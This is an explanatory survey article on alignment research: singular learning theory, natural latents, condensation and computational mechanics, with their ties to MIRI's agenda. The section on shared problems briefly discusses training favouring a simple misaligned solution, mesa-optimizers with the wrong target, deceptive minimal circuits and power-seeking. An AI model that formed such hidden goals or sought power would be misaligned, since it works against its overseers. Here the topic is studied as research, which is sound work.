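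Demski asks for familiarity with logical induction and adds that knowledge of natural latents or condensation would also be useful. An inductor must understand another's beliefs before trusting it, and the two may use different concepts. Wentworth's theory of natural latents could help with this. Here a MIRI researcher is borrowing from a newer program to continue work that MIRI began in 2012.

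## Singular learning theory in alignment research

When MIRI turned to engineering in 2017, it wanted an alternative to gradient descent, so that people could understand an AI system's design from the start. Researchers who use singular learning theory start from the networks that gradient descent produces. Many different networks fit the same training data, and they may behave differently on new inputs. The theory offers a way to predict which of them training is likely to produce.

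Sumio Watanabe, a Japanese mathematician, has developed singular learning theory for more than two decades and set it out in a book in 2009. Before alignment researchers took it up, statisticians mostly used it to choose between models, and epidemiologists applied one of Watanabe's formulas to the spread of Covid-19. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, drew up the agenda for applying it to AI safety. In late October 2023, Timaeus, a new research organisation, announced that it would pursue this agenda.

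The founders of Timaeus came from mathematics and physics. One of them, Jesse Hoogland, had trained under Evan Hubinger at MATS. Hubinger and David Dalrymple, who later led the main paper on guaranteed safe AI, became advisers. Hubinger was also one of the main backers of the $142,000 grant that first funded the group. These ties make Hubinger a closer link to MIRI than an advisory role alone would, but the mathematics came from Watanabe and Murfet.

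### The local learning coefficient

A neural network's behaviour depends on numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts. Many classical statistical models are regular, meaning that every setting of the parameters gives different predictions and the loss around the best setting is shaped like a bowl. Neural networks are singular, because many settings can produce the same function. For example, if the network multiplies a neuron's output by zero, the weights feeding into that neuron can take any value without affecting the result.

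Watanabe's theory measures this freedom by volume. Take a best-fitting parameter w\* and call the amount by which a nearby parameter's loss exceeds the loss at w\* its excess loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameters with excess loss below ε. As ε shrinks towards zero,

> V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m is a positive whole number. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted from a quantity that Watanabe had defined for a whole model. In a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2. In a singular model it is often much smaller, which means that the volume shrinks more slowly and more parameters stay close to optimal.

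Suppose a model has a single parameter w, the best value is 0, and the excess loss is w². The excess loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the excess loss is w⁴ instead, the interval runs from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4), and λ = 1/4. For ε = 0.0001, the first interval has length 0.02 and the second 0.2. One can also think of λ as the number of extra bits of precision in w needed to halve an already small error, which is half a bit in the first case and a quarter of a bit in the second.

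The logarithm appears in examples with two parameters, such as a tiny network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, when the right output is always zero. Its excess loss is proportional to a²b², so the network is perfect whenever a or b is zero, and the perfect parameters form a cross made of the two axes. Levine works out that the area around the cross where the excess loss is below ε shrinks like ε^(1/2) · log(1/ε). So λ is 1/2 and m is 2, whereas a regular model with two parameters would have λ = 1.

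A Bayesian learner does not pick one parameter. It begins with a prior distribution over all of them, and after n examples it weights each parameter by how well that parameter predicted the data. Let Z be the total weight near w\*. The free energy F is −log Z, so a region with low free energy has a large share of the weight. Watanabe proved that, apart from smaller terms,

> F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the average loss at w\* on the n examples. The first term is the cost of fitting the data badly, and the second is the cost of complexity.

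The one-parameter examples show why the flatter solution gets more weight when both fit equally well. With a uniform prior, no sampling noise and a common loss of zero, the total weight near the w² solution is the integral of exp(−nw²), which is about 1.77 · n^(−1/2). The total weight near the w⁴ solution is the integral of exp(−nw⁴), about 1.81 · n^(−1/4). Taking −log of each gives ½ log n and ¼ log n, plus constants. The learner gives the w⁴ solution about ten times as much weight as the w² solution after 10,000 examples, and about a hundred times as much after 100 million, because many more parameters near the w⁴ solution are almost as good as the best one.

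A simpler solution can be favored on smaller datasets even if it fits slightly worse. Suppose the w⁴ solution has 0.001 more loss per example. Its advantage in complexity is ¼ log n and its disadvantage in fit is 0.001n, so it is favored until n reaches about 1,900. Beyond that, the more accurate solution is favored by a growing margin.

Levine also gives the result that connects λ to generalisation. When a model can represent the true distribution exactly, a Bayesian learner's expected error on new data from the same source is about λ/n, where λ is the value for the whole model. A low λ therefore means better predictions as well as a simpler solution, at least on data like the training data.

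Nobody can compute λ by hand for a large network. Lau and colleagues estimate it by starting from the trained parameters and taking many small gradient steps with random noise added, while a weak pull keeps the parameters from wandering off. The estimate is

> nβ × (average loss along the way − loss at the start)

with β = 1/log n, which weakens the influence of the data so that the sampler explores more widely. In an idealised version without the pull, this returns exactly 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴.

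Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices together and are among the few networks for which mathematicians have derived λ exactly. The estimates agreed closely with the exact values in networks of up to 100 million parameters. They also found that training an image classifier with higher learning rates and smaller batches gave lower estimates and better accuracy on test images. The true λ of such a network is unknown, however, so these estimates are useful only for comparisons.

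### Stages of learning in a small transformer

If λ measures how complex a solution is, it should change when a network learns something new. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, using a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They estimated λ throughout training and divided the run into five stages using the plateaus in the curve, where λ briefly stopped rising or falling. They then checked whether the model's behaviour or internal structure had changed in each stage.

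| Training steps | What changed in the model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | It learned which token (word or part of a word) tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | It began to use the positions of tokens and learned common phrases of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that look back at the previous token developed |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

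Heads are the parts of a transformer that move information from one position in a text to another. The heads in the third and fourth stages together make up an induction circuit, which lets a model continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. If "the cat" has already occurred, the circuit makes "cat" more likely after the next "the".

Hoogland and colleagues set the stage boundaries without using any measure of what the model had learned, so the match with known circuits is fairly good evidence that λ tracks something real. Other training runs gave similar stages. But the method only shows that changes in λ and new structure appear at the same time, not that the changes in λ cause the structure to form. The third stage is also awkward for the theory, because the estimated λ fell during it. In the usual account, the learner moves from simple, less accurate solutions to complex, more accurate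 ones, as in the case with 1,900 examples, so λ should rise. Hoogland and colleagues say that fully explaining the stages in which λ falls is an open problem.

When Timaeus launched, it was unclear how common sudden transitions are in training and whether they are a good target for alignment research. In a progress report about four months later, Timaeus said it had begun calling the transitions "developmental stages", a term from biology, because they need not be fast when measured in training steps. It had also become more confident that enough important structure forms in distinct stages for the approach to work.

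### Larger models

Researchers have since applied these methods to much bigger networks. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) linked λ to how far a network can be compressed, and this line of work has reached models of 6.9 billion parameters. Levine mentions a 2026 report in which Timaeus used related estimators to find tens of thousands of candidate structures in a model of 1.4 billion parameters. Estimates are harder to check in large models, because nobody has an independent account of most of what happens inside them.

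In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) obtained such an account for one skill, matching closing brackets to opening ones. They studied Pythia-1B, an open language model with 154 saved snapshots from its training. They first identified a circuit for the task by interfering with parts of the network and observing how its predictions changed. Then they measured the geometry of the loss around each of the model's 144 components at every snapshot and compared these measurements with the circuit.

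The results are mixed. When a component's effect on the predictions changed between snapshots, the total curvature of the loss around it tended to change too, with a median rank correlation of 0.51. Much of this correlation came from a trend shared across the whole model, so total curvature does little to identify which component is responsible for a change in the predictions. The number of directions in which a component cannot move freely was more specific to the component, but it did not track the growth of circuit components that had already formed.

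Curvature is also a standard measure that can be computed without singular learning theory. The theory adds something only where curvature is uninformative. For example, the curvature of w⁴ at w = 0 is zero, as it is for a parameter with no effect, but w⁴ contributes 1/4 to λ while the parameter with no effect contributes nothing.

Ji and colleagues also found a fault in the usual estimator at this scale. With standard settings, the sampler moves each weight by several times the weight's own size and changes the model's predictions, so it leaves the neighbourhood of the trained network. A pull back toward the trained weights can prevent this, but a pull that strong outweighs the data, and the estimate then reflects little else. This casts some doubt on earlier estimates for large language models, despite the good results in deep linear networks.

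### The objection from gradient descent

Watanabe's theorems are about Bayesian learners, but nobody trains large networks that way. A Bayesian learner spreads probability over all possible parameter settings. Gradient descent follows a single path from a random starting point and could miss the region with the lowest free energy. The formula F ≈ nL + λ log n would then hold for Bayesian learners but would not describe how real networks learn. Levine calls this a central open question.

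Part of the reply is that gradient descent, with the right kind of noise added and run for long enough, visits parameters in proportion to their Bayesian weight. The estimator of λ is based on this idea. Ordinary training also has noise, because each step uses a small random batch of data, but it is a different kind of noise, and training stops long before the process could settle.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) concede in *You Are What You Eat* that gradient descent need not find the most probable parameters, but the rest of the reply is evidence from experiments on small transformers that learn linear regression. These networks first approached a solution that generalises, with a lower estimated λ, and later moved to one that memorises the training tasks, with a higher λ. A Bayesian learner given more and more data would move between these solutions in the same order.

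Wang and Murfet (2026) ran a more direct test in *Patterning*, where they tried to use λ to control what networks learn. They trained small transformers to classify whether strings of parentheses were properly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order. A network could therefore classify every training example correctly either by checking the nesting or by only checking that the two counts matched. The excluded strings show which rule a network learned, because only a network that checks the nesting will reject them.

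Wang and Murfet estimated how giving more weight to each of about a thousand training strings would change the λ of each solution. Strings that were properly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end most increased the λ of the nesting rule relative to that of counting. If gradient descent tends towards solutions with low λ, adding more of these strings should push networks towards counting. Wang and Murfet trained 100 networks on the altered data, and all of them learned to count. Their average accuracy on the excluded strings was 0.4%, compared with 31% for networks trained on the original data. Without the theory, one might have expected the near misses to teach networks to check the nesting more carefully.

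The attempt to push networks the other way was less convincing. Average accuracy rose to about 50%, as intended, but not for the planned reason. The added strings should have raised the λ of counting, but they lowered λ for both rules, and more for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data was too large for their approximation, which assumes very small changes.

Wang and Murfet still describe the match between gradient descent and Bayesian learning as a hypothesis. Their experiments are good evidence that λ can predict which of two known solutions gradient descent tends to reach in a small network. In a large model, nobody has a list of the possible solutions to compare.

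### Citations and shared problems

These singular learning theory papers cite almost none of the mathematics of agent foundations. Lau and colleagues cite no MIRI work in their revised preprint, and neither do Wang and Murfet in their January 2026 preprint. Hoogland and colleagues cite neither "Logical Induction" nor "Embedded Agency" in a later revision of their paper, though they thank Hubinger for helpful conversations.

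The 2025 preprint of *You Are What You Eat* has more to do with MIRI. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues do not cite "Logical Induction", "Embedded Agency" or any of the tiling papers, but they do cite other work by people who worked at MIRI or with it, including:

- Yudkowsky's report on "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004), which MIRI published under its earlier name, the Singularity Institute
- Yudkowsky's post "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007)
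- Kosoy's learning-theoretic research agenda (2018)
- Hubinger's post "Are Minimal Circuits Deceptive?" (2019)
- the 2019 paper on mesa-optimizers, by Hubinger, Garrabrant and others
- Soares's post "Deep Deceptiveness" (2023)

Most of these are part of MIRI's general case that AI is dangerous. Kosoy's agenda is the closest to agent foundations mathematics, but it appears only as one of seven references for the remark that generalisation matters throughout AI safety.

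Levine's survey cites "Logical Induction" in its section on cooperation between programs, as a way for one program to estimate what another will do. Its section on singular learning theory does not mention logical induction.

The strongest link between the problems studied concerns goals that form inside a trained system, which Demski and Garrabrant discuss under subsystem alignment. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues imagine a training problem with two solutions, a simple misaligned one and a complex aligned one that fits the data better. By the free energy formula, a Bayesian learner may still prefer the misaligned solution until it has seen enough data, just as it preferred the w⁴ solution for 1,900 examples. So training may not produce the intended behaviour even when the data specify it perfectly. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also acknowledge the link themselves, saying that others have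 widely discussed the connection between simplicity and misalignment and citing the mesa-optimizer paper.

Wang and Murfet apply the same reasoning to an agent that is rewarded for reaching cheese, which is usually in a corner. "Go to the corner" may be a simpler policy than "go to the cheese", and training may favour it even though it earns less. They suggest that power-seeking could arise similarly if acquiring resources is a pattern that recurs across many environments. But they call such applications "prospective", and their experiments involve no agents with goals. In its early progress report, Timaeus likewise only hoped that later work would explain goal-directedness and power-seeking.

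The two programs also study different parts of the problem. The worry about a mesa-optimizer is that its internal search has the wrong target. The learning coefficient ranks solutions by complexity, but it does not show whether a solution contains a search or what the search's target is. Singular learning theory has no definition of a goal, though it may help explain why training produces one solution rather than another that does equally well.

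Realizability is less of a shared problem than it first appears, because singular learning theory can use a weaker assumption. Levine states Watanabe's theorem for models that can represent the truth exactly. Lau and colleagues replace this assumption with a condition from Watanabe's later work, which bounds how much the difference in loss between a parameter and the best one can vary from example to example. The condition implies that all best-fitting parameters make the same predictions.

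Demski and Garrabrant's coin example violates Watanabe's condition. The learner has two false hypotheses about a fair coin that fit equally well on average but make different predictions, so it never settles on either. The condition allows a model to be wrong about the world, but it rules out the kind of error that made realizability a problem for MIRI.

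## Natural latents and condensation

Under Watanabe's condition, all the best-fitting settings of a network make the same predictions. But two models can make the same predictions and still explain the world in different terms. A doctor and a machine might predict the same recoveries while grouping the patients' symptoms into different diseases. The diseases are latent variables, because neither observes them directly. If the machine's conclusions are expressed in terms of its own diseases, the doctor needs a translation, which may not exist.

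MIRI encountered this problem when considering how to give an AI system a goal. In the 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein imagined programmers who want a system to make diamond and who define diamond as carbon atoms bonded in a certain pattern. If the system later replaces its atomic model of physics with one of protons, neutrons and electrons, it may find no carbon atoms in the new model, and its goal would no longer refer to anything. Finding the programmers' concepts in the system's model is called ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of basic things in a model. Demski and Garrabrant discuss this problem under embedded world models.

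John Wentworth approached the problem from outside MIRI. He uses the term "natural abstractions" for concepts that many different minds would arrive at. The AXRP interview *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022) presents them as his route to understanding agency in general, whether in bacteria looking for sugar or in financial markets.

Wentworth has also connected abstraction to agent foundations. In *Results don't discuss encoding/representation of abstractions*, a forum exchange with critics of his work, he said that people would see the importance of abstraction only after trying agent foundations problems, failing, and repeatedly finding that they needed a proper model of abstraction. He was presumably describing his own experience, which suggests that he came to the problem through agent foundations. Without this remark, one could suppose that he and MIRI had each inherited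 the problem from philosophy, since it is much older than MIRI. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine wrote in 1975 about theories that fit the same evidence but posit different things.

### When translation is certain to work

People share concepts. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have identified most of the candidate meanings before they hear it. Separately trained neural networks also seem to develop similar internal representations. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from this evidence and look for conditions under which one agent's concepts are guaranteed to translate into another's.

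The theory concerns two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who predict the same two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂. Each agent uses its own latent variable to explain the connection between X₁ and X₂. The theory relies on two properties that such a variable may have.

A latent variable *mediates* between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once its value is known. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two series of rolls of the same possibly loaded die. The first series helps predict the second only because it is evidence about the die's bias, so someone who already knew the bias would learn nothing about the second series from the first.

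A latent variable is *redundant* if X₁ and X₂ are each enough on their own to work out its value. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of the bicycle, because any one patch shows the colour.

A *natural latent* has both properties. In a gas at equilibrium, any sizeable region is enough to determine the temperature, and the detailed states of distant regions are independent once the temperature is known. Temperature is therefore a natural latent, to a good approximation.

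The central theorem connects the two properties:

> If Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is redundant across X₁ and X₂, then Λ determines Λ′.

Wentworth and Lorell prove the result with diagrams, in a form that allows for approximation errors. A short argument is enough when both properties hold exactly and the variables are discrete, like dice rolls.

1. Fix a value of Λ. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so anything computed from X₁ alone is independent of anything computed from X₂ alone.
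2. By redundancy, one can compute Λ′ from X₁ and also from X₂. The two answers are independent of each other, but they are always equal.
3. Let p be the probability that Λ′ has some particular value. Both computations give that value with probability p, because they always agree, and with probability p², because they are independent. So p = p², which means that p is 0 or 1.
4. Once Λ is fixed, then, Λ′ has only one possible value. In other words, Λ′ is a function of Λ.

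The translation theorem follows quickly:

Suppose Alice and Bob assign the same joint probabilities to X₁ and X₂, and each uses a latent variable that mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is also redundant.

If Alice's latent is redundant, the central theorem applies, because Bob's latent mediates. For the other direction, the assumption is that Alice's latent is a function of any mediating latent Bob chooses. Bob may choose X₁ itself, which mediates because someone who knows X₁ learns nothing more about it from X₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could equally have chosen X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂, which makes it redundant. If both agents use natural latents, each latent determines the other.

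Neither model has to be true, so the theorem does not need realizability. Alice and Bob could be wrong about X₁ and X₂ in exactly the same way and still translate. They can also disagree about everything else.

The remaining assumptions are demanding, however. The agents must divide what they observe into the same X₁ and X₂, and their predictions about the two must match exactly. The theorem allows for small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it does not cover agents whose predictions differ slightly. An AI system that knows more physics than its programmers will predict some things better than they do, so to apply the theorem they would have to find a part of the world where its extra knowledge doesn't change the predictions.

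In a version from March 2025, Wentworth and Lorell used a weaker definition of redundancy, which required only that any single observable could be left out without losing information about the latent variable. A latent could then include an irrelevant coin toss and still count as natural, and the theorem needed a further assumption about how Alice's and Bob's latents were related. The September version requires each observable to determine the latent, which makes the theorem cleaner, but fewer variables satisfy the definition.

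### Two batches of coin flips

Exact natural latents are rare. Wentworth and Lorell point out that one exists only when some fact can be determined from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that fact. Suppose two neighbours each take an umbrella on half of all days and make the same choice nine times out of ten. Every combination of choices sometimes occurs, so nothing that varies can be determined with certainty from each choice alone. A constant can, but it does not explain why the neighbours usually agree, so this case has no exact natural latent. The obvious approximations are also poor. A constant leaves about 0.53 bits of shared information unexplained. Using one neighbour's choice as the latent explains all the shared information, but knowing the other's choice still leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about that latent.

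Measuring errors in bits makes the theory of natural latents usable for approximate cases. The redundancy error is the average uncertainty about a latent variable that remains after seeing one of the observables, X₁ or X₂. The mediation error is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once the mediator is known. If Λ is the mediator and Λ′ the redundant variable, the uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

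Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with Carol, who has a coin of unknown bias and initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority result is nearly redundant, because both batches will have the same one unless the coin is almost fair.

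The second batch leaves an average uncertainty of about 0.058 bits about the first batch's majority. A rough check gives about 0.06 bits. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is in real doubt only if the bias lies within 0.03 of one half. That has a probability of about 6%, and the uncertainty is then about one bit. With no mediation error, the theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the majority.

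The bound is loose here. The factor of two allows for an error in each batch, but the first batch determines its own majority exactly. Counting the errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058. The uncertainty calculated directly is about 0.04 bits.

Carol's majority result is not a natural latent, because it does not mediate. If she remembers only that heads won the first batch, learning that the batch had 900 heads would still change her prediction for the second. The bias is a better candidate, and Wentworth and Lorell give the bias of a die as an intuitive example. But no finite number of flips determines the bias exactly. Rounding it makes it easier to determine from either batch, but the batches then still share some information given the rounded value. Finer rounding improves mediation but weakens redundancy.

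The grouping of observations also matters, because the error bound grows with the number of observables. Treating 1,000 rolls as 1,000 separate observables therefore gives a poor guarantee, and grouping them into two observables of 500 rolls each gives a much better one.

### Soares's review of the earlier theorems

Wentworth had claimed mathematical results about abstraction for some years before 2025, and some of the closest scrutiny came from MIRI. In *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research*, Soares (2023) reports studying the work over the previous year, partly by questioning Wentworth throughout a journey of about 36 hours.

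Soares shared the aim, hoping that ordinary concepts such as trees and windows might be unavoidable in much the way that energy is when predicting the behavior of a gas. Without simulating every collision, the best anyone can do to predict a particle's velocity after a long time is to use a standard probability distribution that depends on the gas's energy. Even a superintelligence would need the concept of energy, or something equivalent. Soares described the hope as a "dream" developed independently at MIRI years earlier, in discussion with others, but Soares's own attempts had not worked out.

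This is direct evidence that MIRI researchers worked on the same problem as Wentworth, although none of the three works contains a theorem about it. It also suggests that Wentworth did not get his approach from them, since Soares had tried to reach the same goal in a different way.

One of Soares's examples concerned a side argument that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents. A market of two people, Alice and Bob, is offered a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, then another in which Alice gains $3 and Bob loses $1. In Wentworth's account, the market rejects both deals because one member loses in each, even though accepting both would leave each person $2 better off. Soares replied that two sensible traders would accept both, or agree in advance to share the gains. Wentworth seems to have changed his mind during the conversation.

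The main objections were to the mathematics of abstraction. One theorem concerned a large collection of variables whose values are repeatedly redrawn at random, one at a time, given the values of all the others. Wentworth claimed that the facts about the collection that survive this process account for all the information that far-away variables carry about anything else. The result required infinitely many variables. Soares objected that real collections are finite, and found an example in which finite collections did not approach the infinite case.

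Another theorem generalised a classical result about when a short summary can replace a large amount of data, as an average and a variance can replace a long list of people's heights. It showed what form the probabilities must take if a short summary exists. Soares thought the theorem assumed the interesting part, because the puzzle is why the world so often allows short summaries. Wentworth agreed that there was a "great big gap" and admitted that he had confused the summary with the thing it summarised.

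Soares also complained that Wentworth's descriptions of the results overstated what the theorems proved. Overall, he thought the technical work was shoddy in places but the intuitions were good, and he was glad that Wentworth was pursuing them.

Wentworth replied that he had definitely underestimated how hard it would be to extend the results to finite approximations, but he doubted that this fully explained the difference in perception. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) formalised several of Wentworth's proofs and questioned the agenda's progress and its relevance to alignment. Soares rated this longer critique above the MIRI review. Wentworth made a similar concession to Chan, Lang and Jenner.

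The 2025 theorem answers the objection about infinity because it works for two observables, and in Carol's case one can calculate the errors for an ordinary number of flips. Wentworth and Lorell state their assumptions plainly and call the conditions a first step.

The objection about summaries still applies, because the definition assumes that good summaries exist. Redundancy means that one function computes the latent variable from X₁ and another computes it from X₂. Wentworth and Lorell state precisely when such functions exist in the exact case, but they don't explain why this should happen often in the real world. Besides the coin, they discuss a gas, a die and a random process in which some quantity changes much more slowly than the rest, but they give no calculations for these examples, and there is still no theorem about windows.

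Soares also suspected that a definition loose enough to include windows would admit many natural abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and goals would determine which ones it used. The translation theorem does not rule this out, because it shows only that Alice can translate a natural latent if she has one. Wentworth and Lorell offer only an informal argument that different minds will tend to use natural latents. They suggest that a system with limited memory would save space by keeping the smallest variable that mediates.

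### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat, a mathematician MIRI hired in 2017, developed a different theory of shared concepts and presented it at the Odyssey conference in 2025 as "Condensation: A Theory of Concepts". It is about forty pages of mathematics. The first popular account, Demski's *Condensation* (2025), explains the idea with a story about an information desk.

The clerks have a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and a clerk then fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The system is judged by the total amount of text fetched, where less is better. Shelf space and the clerk's thinking don't count.

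Ordinary data compression instead aims to make the whole file as short as possible, and one usually has to unpack all of it to read any part. Keeping topics in separate notebooks is useful at the desk because visitors seldom ask about everything, but it also helps to share material between topics. For example, fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations. If each of their notebooks included a chapter on the subject, the clerk would have to fetch that chapter twice for a visitor who asked about both. Putting the chapter in a third notebook with both tags avoids this duplication.

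In Eisenstat's version, the answers are random variables, the notebooks are latent variables and entropy takes the place of length. The latents tagged for an answer must together be enough to reconstruct it. When the clerk always fetches a general notebook along with a specialised one, the specialised one counts only for the information it adds. The total counted for a set of questions can't be less than the information in their answers, and a condensation is perfect if it reaches this minimum for every set.

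*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives an example with three words. A fair coin chooses a topic, animals or tools. Each word is then chosen at random from two on that topic, "cat" or "dog" for animals and "hammer" or "saw" for tools. The data contain four bits, one for the topic and one for the choice of each word. The table lists three ways to store the data and the number of bits each uses.

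| Arrangement | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | All three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word stored whole | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic tagged for all three words | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Topic tagged for words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Minimum possible | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Only the second arrangement is perfect. In the third, the topic has to be stored again with word 1, so anyone who asks about words 1 and 2 has to read the topic twice.

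Eisenstat's main result is that good condensations of the same variables must resemble each other. If two condensations are perfect, then for any group of variables, the latents tagged for every variable in the group together contain the same information in both. Any perfect condensation of the three words must therefore have the equivalent of the topic tagged for all three. A more general version gives bounds for condensations that are slightly imperfect.

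#### How the two theories compare

Kirchner's topic is also an exact natural latent. Any single word reveals the topic, and the words are independent once it is known. More generally, every exact natural latent gives a perfect condensation. Tag the natural latent Λ for all the variables, and store separately whatever else each variable contains. The cost of asking about X₁ and X₂ is then

> H(Λ) + H(X₁ given Λ) + H(X₂ given Λ)

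where H stands for entropy. By mediation, this equals the information in Λ, X₁ and X₂ together. By redundancy, Λ adds nothing to what X₁ already reveals, so the cost equals the information in X₁ and X₂, which is the minimum.

The reverse is false, because condensation can describe concepts that only some of the variables share. Suppose three witnesses see a robbery. The first saw the colour of the getaway car, the second saw the colours of the car and the driver's hair, and the third saw only the hair colour. The first and third observations have nothing in common, so no natural latent covers all three. A perfect condensation still exists, with the car's colour tagged for the first two witnesses and the hair colour tagged for the last two.

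Condensation also keeps details that belong to a single variable, such as the choice between "cat" and "dog", while natural latents leave them out. Eisenstat avoids calling the basic variables observations. Dividing experience into separate observations already imposes some concepts on it, so Demski suggests thinking of the variables as questions that someone wants answered.

Perfect condensations do not always exist either. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin, and a third person reports whether the results matched. Any two of these three facts are independent, so in a perfect condensation no two of them could share a latent. Storing them separately takes three bits, but together they contain only two bits of information, because any two determine the third.

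Wentworth and Eisenstat also have different philosophical aims. According to Demski, Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's theory is too objective because it suggests there is one right way to represent the world. Eisenstat would rather describe what agents have in common without assuming this. But Demski adds that the mathematics of condensation does not yet reflect this difference, since it also identifies a correct set of latents when its conditions hold.

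#### Problems with the theory

Demski is enthusiastic but acknowledges weak points. The clerks have unlimited computation, unlike real minds. The rule for fetching notebooks is also artificial. If a master notebook could tell the clerk which others to fetch, the most efficient arrangement would be one compressed answer for each question, with no shared concepts. Demski thinks a better theory might balance the amount of storage against the amount of retrieval.

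*Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) looks for less artificial examples and weaker conditions. One difficulty, much like the one Soares had with windows, arises in modeling a picture of a tree. A good model might have one latent variable for the tree's position and rough shape and others for its branches. The strongest form of the theorem requires that the tree's latent can be worked out without looking at the area around a large branch, but someone who hasn't seen that area may misjudge the tree's shape. The requirement is met when the tree is much larger than its branches, but not when the sizes are closer.

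In other cases, even good models may not match one to one. For example, if a particle moves one step left or right at random each second, two people might summarise its path by recording its position at different moments. Not every entry in either record has an exact counterpart in the other, but a few entries from one are enough to guess an entry in the other with reasonable confidence. Eisenstat wants theorems that cover this weaker kind of agreement.

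Kirchner tried the theory on small language models. Since Eisenstat's paper does not say how to find a good condensation, Kirchner used existing methods to extract candidate concepts from the models, then scored them. One of these methods, the sparse autoencoder, looks for features that are rarely active. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, it got 86% of the way to the best possible score. On the openings of children's stories, it also did better than principal component analysis, a standard statistical method.

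The ranking reversed on a task where the model had to recognise which of fifty words was repeated. Kirchner allowed each method only a few yes-or-no features. The sparse autoencoder used its features to pick out single words, while principal component analysis divided the fifty words into broad groups, which conveys more information. On random text from the web, no method did noticeably better than storing each word separately. These results suggest that the score measures something sensible, but Kirchner did not test the main theorem by checking whether two good condensations of the same data contain the same concepts.

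### What the two theories cite

The September 2025 version of *Natural Latents* cites five works, none from MIRI: Quine's 1975 paper, Judea Pearl's book on causality, a paper on sparse autoencoders, a blog post about merging language models and a paper arguing that different neural networks converge on similar representations. The March version cites the same five. A reader of the paper alone would trace the problem to Quine, but Wentworth's forum comments present abstraction as something people discover they need when working on agent foundations. Levine's survey cites both natural latents and condensation.

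Eisenstat's 2026 post also has five references, all about condensation: Eisenstat's own paper, two posts by Demski, and two works by newer writers on the theory. None of the three works is among them. Demski's second post, *Condensation and relevance* (2026), came out of conversations with Eisenstat and develops the point that one can answer typical questions from a small part of a well-organised store. The reference list shows two former MIRI colleagues still working together on theory, but it doesn't connect their new subject to MIRI's published results.

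Outsiders group condensation with natural latents. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, lists Eisenstat alongside Wentworth and Lorell and estimates that the area has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers. Eisenstat also acknowledges that the condensation paper's motivation is similar to Wentworth's. Only condensation has a personnel link to MIRI, but the mathematics of the two theories is surprisingly similar. Both use Shannon's information theory to prove that two good models must share some of their latent variables.

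Both theories also leave out the problem that logical induction was meant to solve, which is how to reason with limited computation. Alice and Bob know all the consequences of their probabilities, and the clerks can carry out any calculation, however long. One latent variable may be a function of another even if computing it would take longer than the age of the universe. The translation theorem would then guarantee Alice a translation that she could never use.

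## Computational mechanics applied to transformers

Natural latents and condensation are theories about the latent variables that two finished models must share. Computational mechanics describes what a single observer, receiving data piece by piece, must keep track of to predict the rest. Paul Riechers and Adam Shai founded Simplex, a research organisation, to apply it to AI. In Daniel Filan's interview *36 - Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* (2024), Riechers traces the theory to the challenge that chaos theory posed for physics. Even with exact equations of motion, physicists can predict a chaotic system only so far ahead, so they wanted to know what the best possible prediction requires. The physicist Jim Crutchfield has led the work since then.

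An observer cannot store the whole past, because the number of possible pasts grows exponentially with their length. The theory therefore groups together pasts that give the same probabilities for every possible future, and the observer only has to remember which group the actual past belongs to.

Suppose a source repeats a pattern of 0, then 1, then a random bit, and someone starts watching at an unknown point. If the first two symbols are 01, the next must be the random bit, and the one after that must be 0. If the first two are 10, the next symbol is again equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after that is 0 only a quarter of the time. These pasts give the same prediction for the next symbol but belong to different groups. An observer who merged them would predict the next symbol just as well but the one after it less well. So a system that always predicts the next symbol as well as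 possible has to keep whatever information bears on the entire future. Cosma Shalizi and Crutchfield published a theorem to this effect in 2001.

### One belief update with numbers

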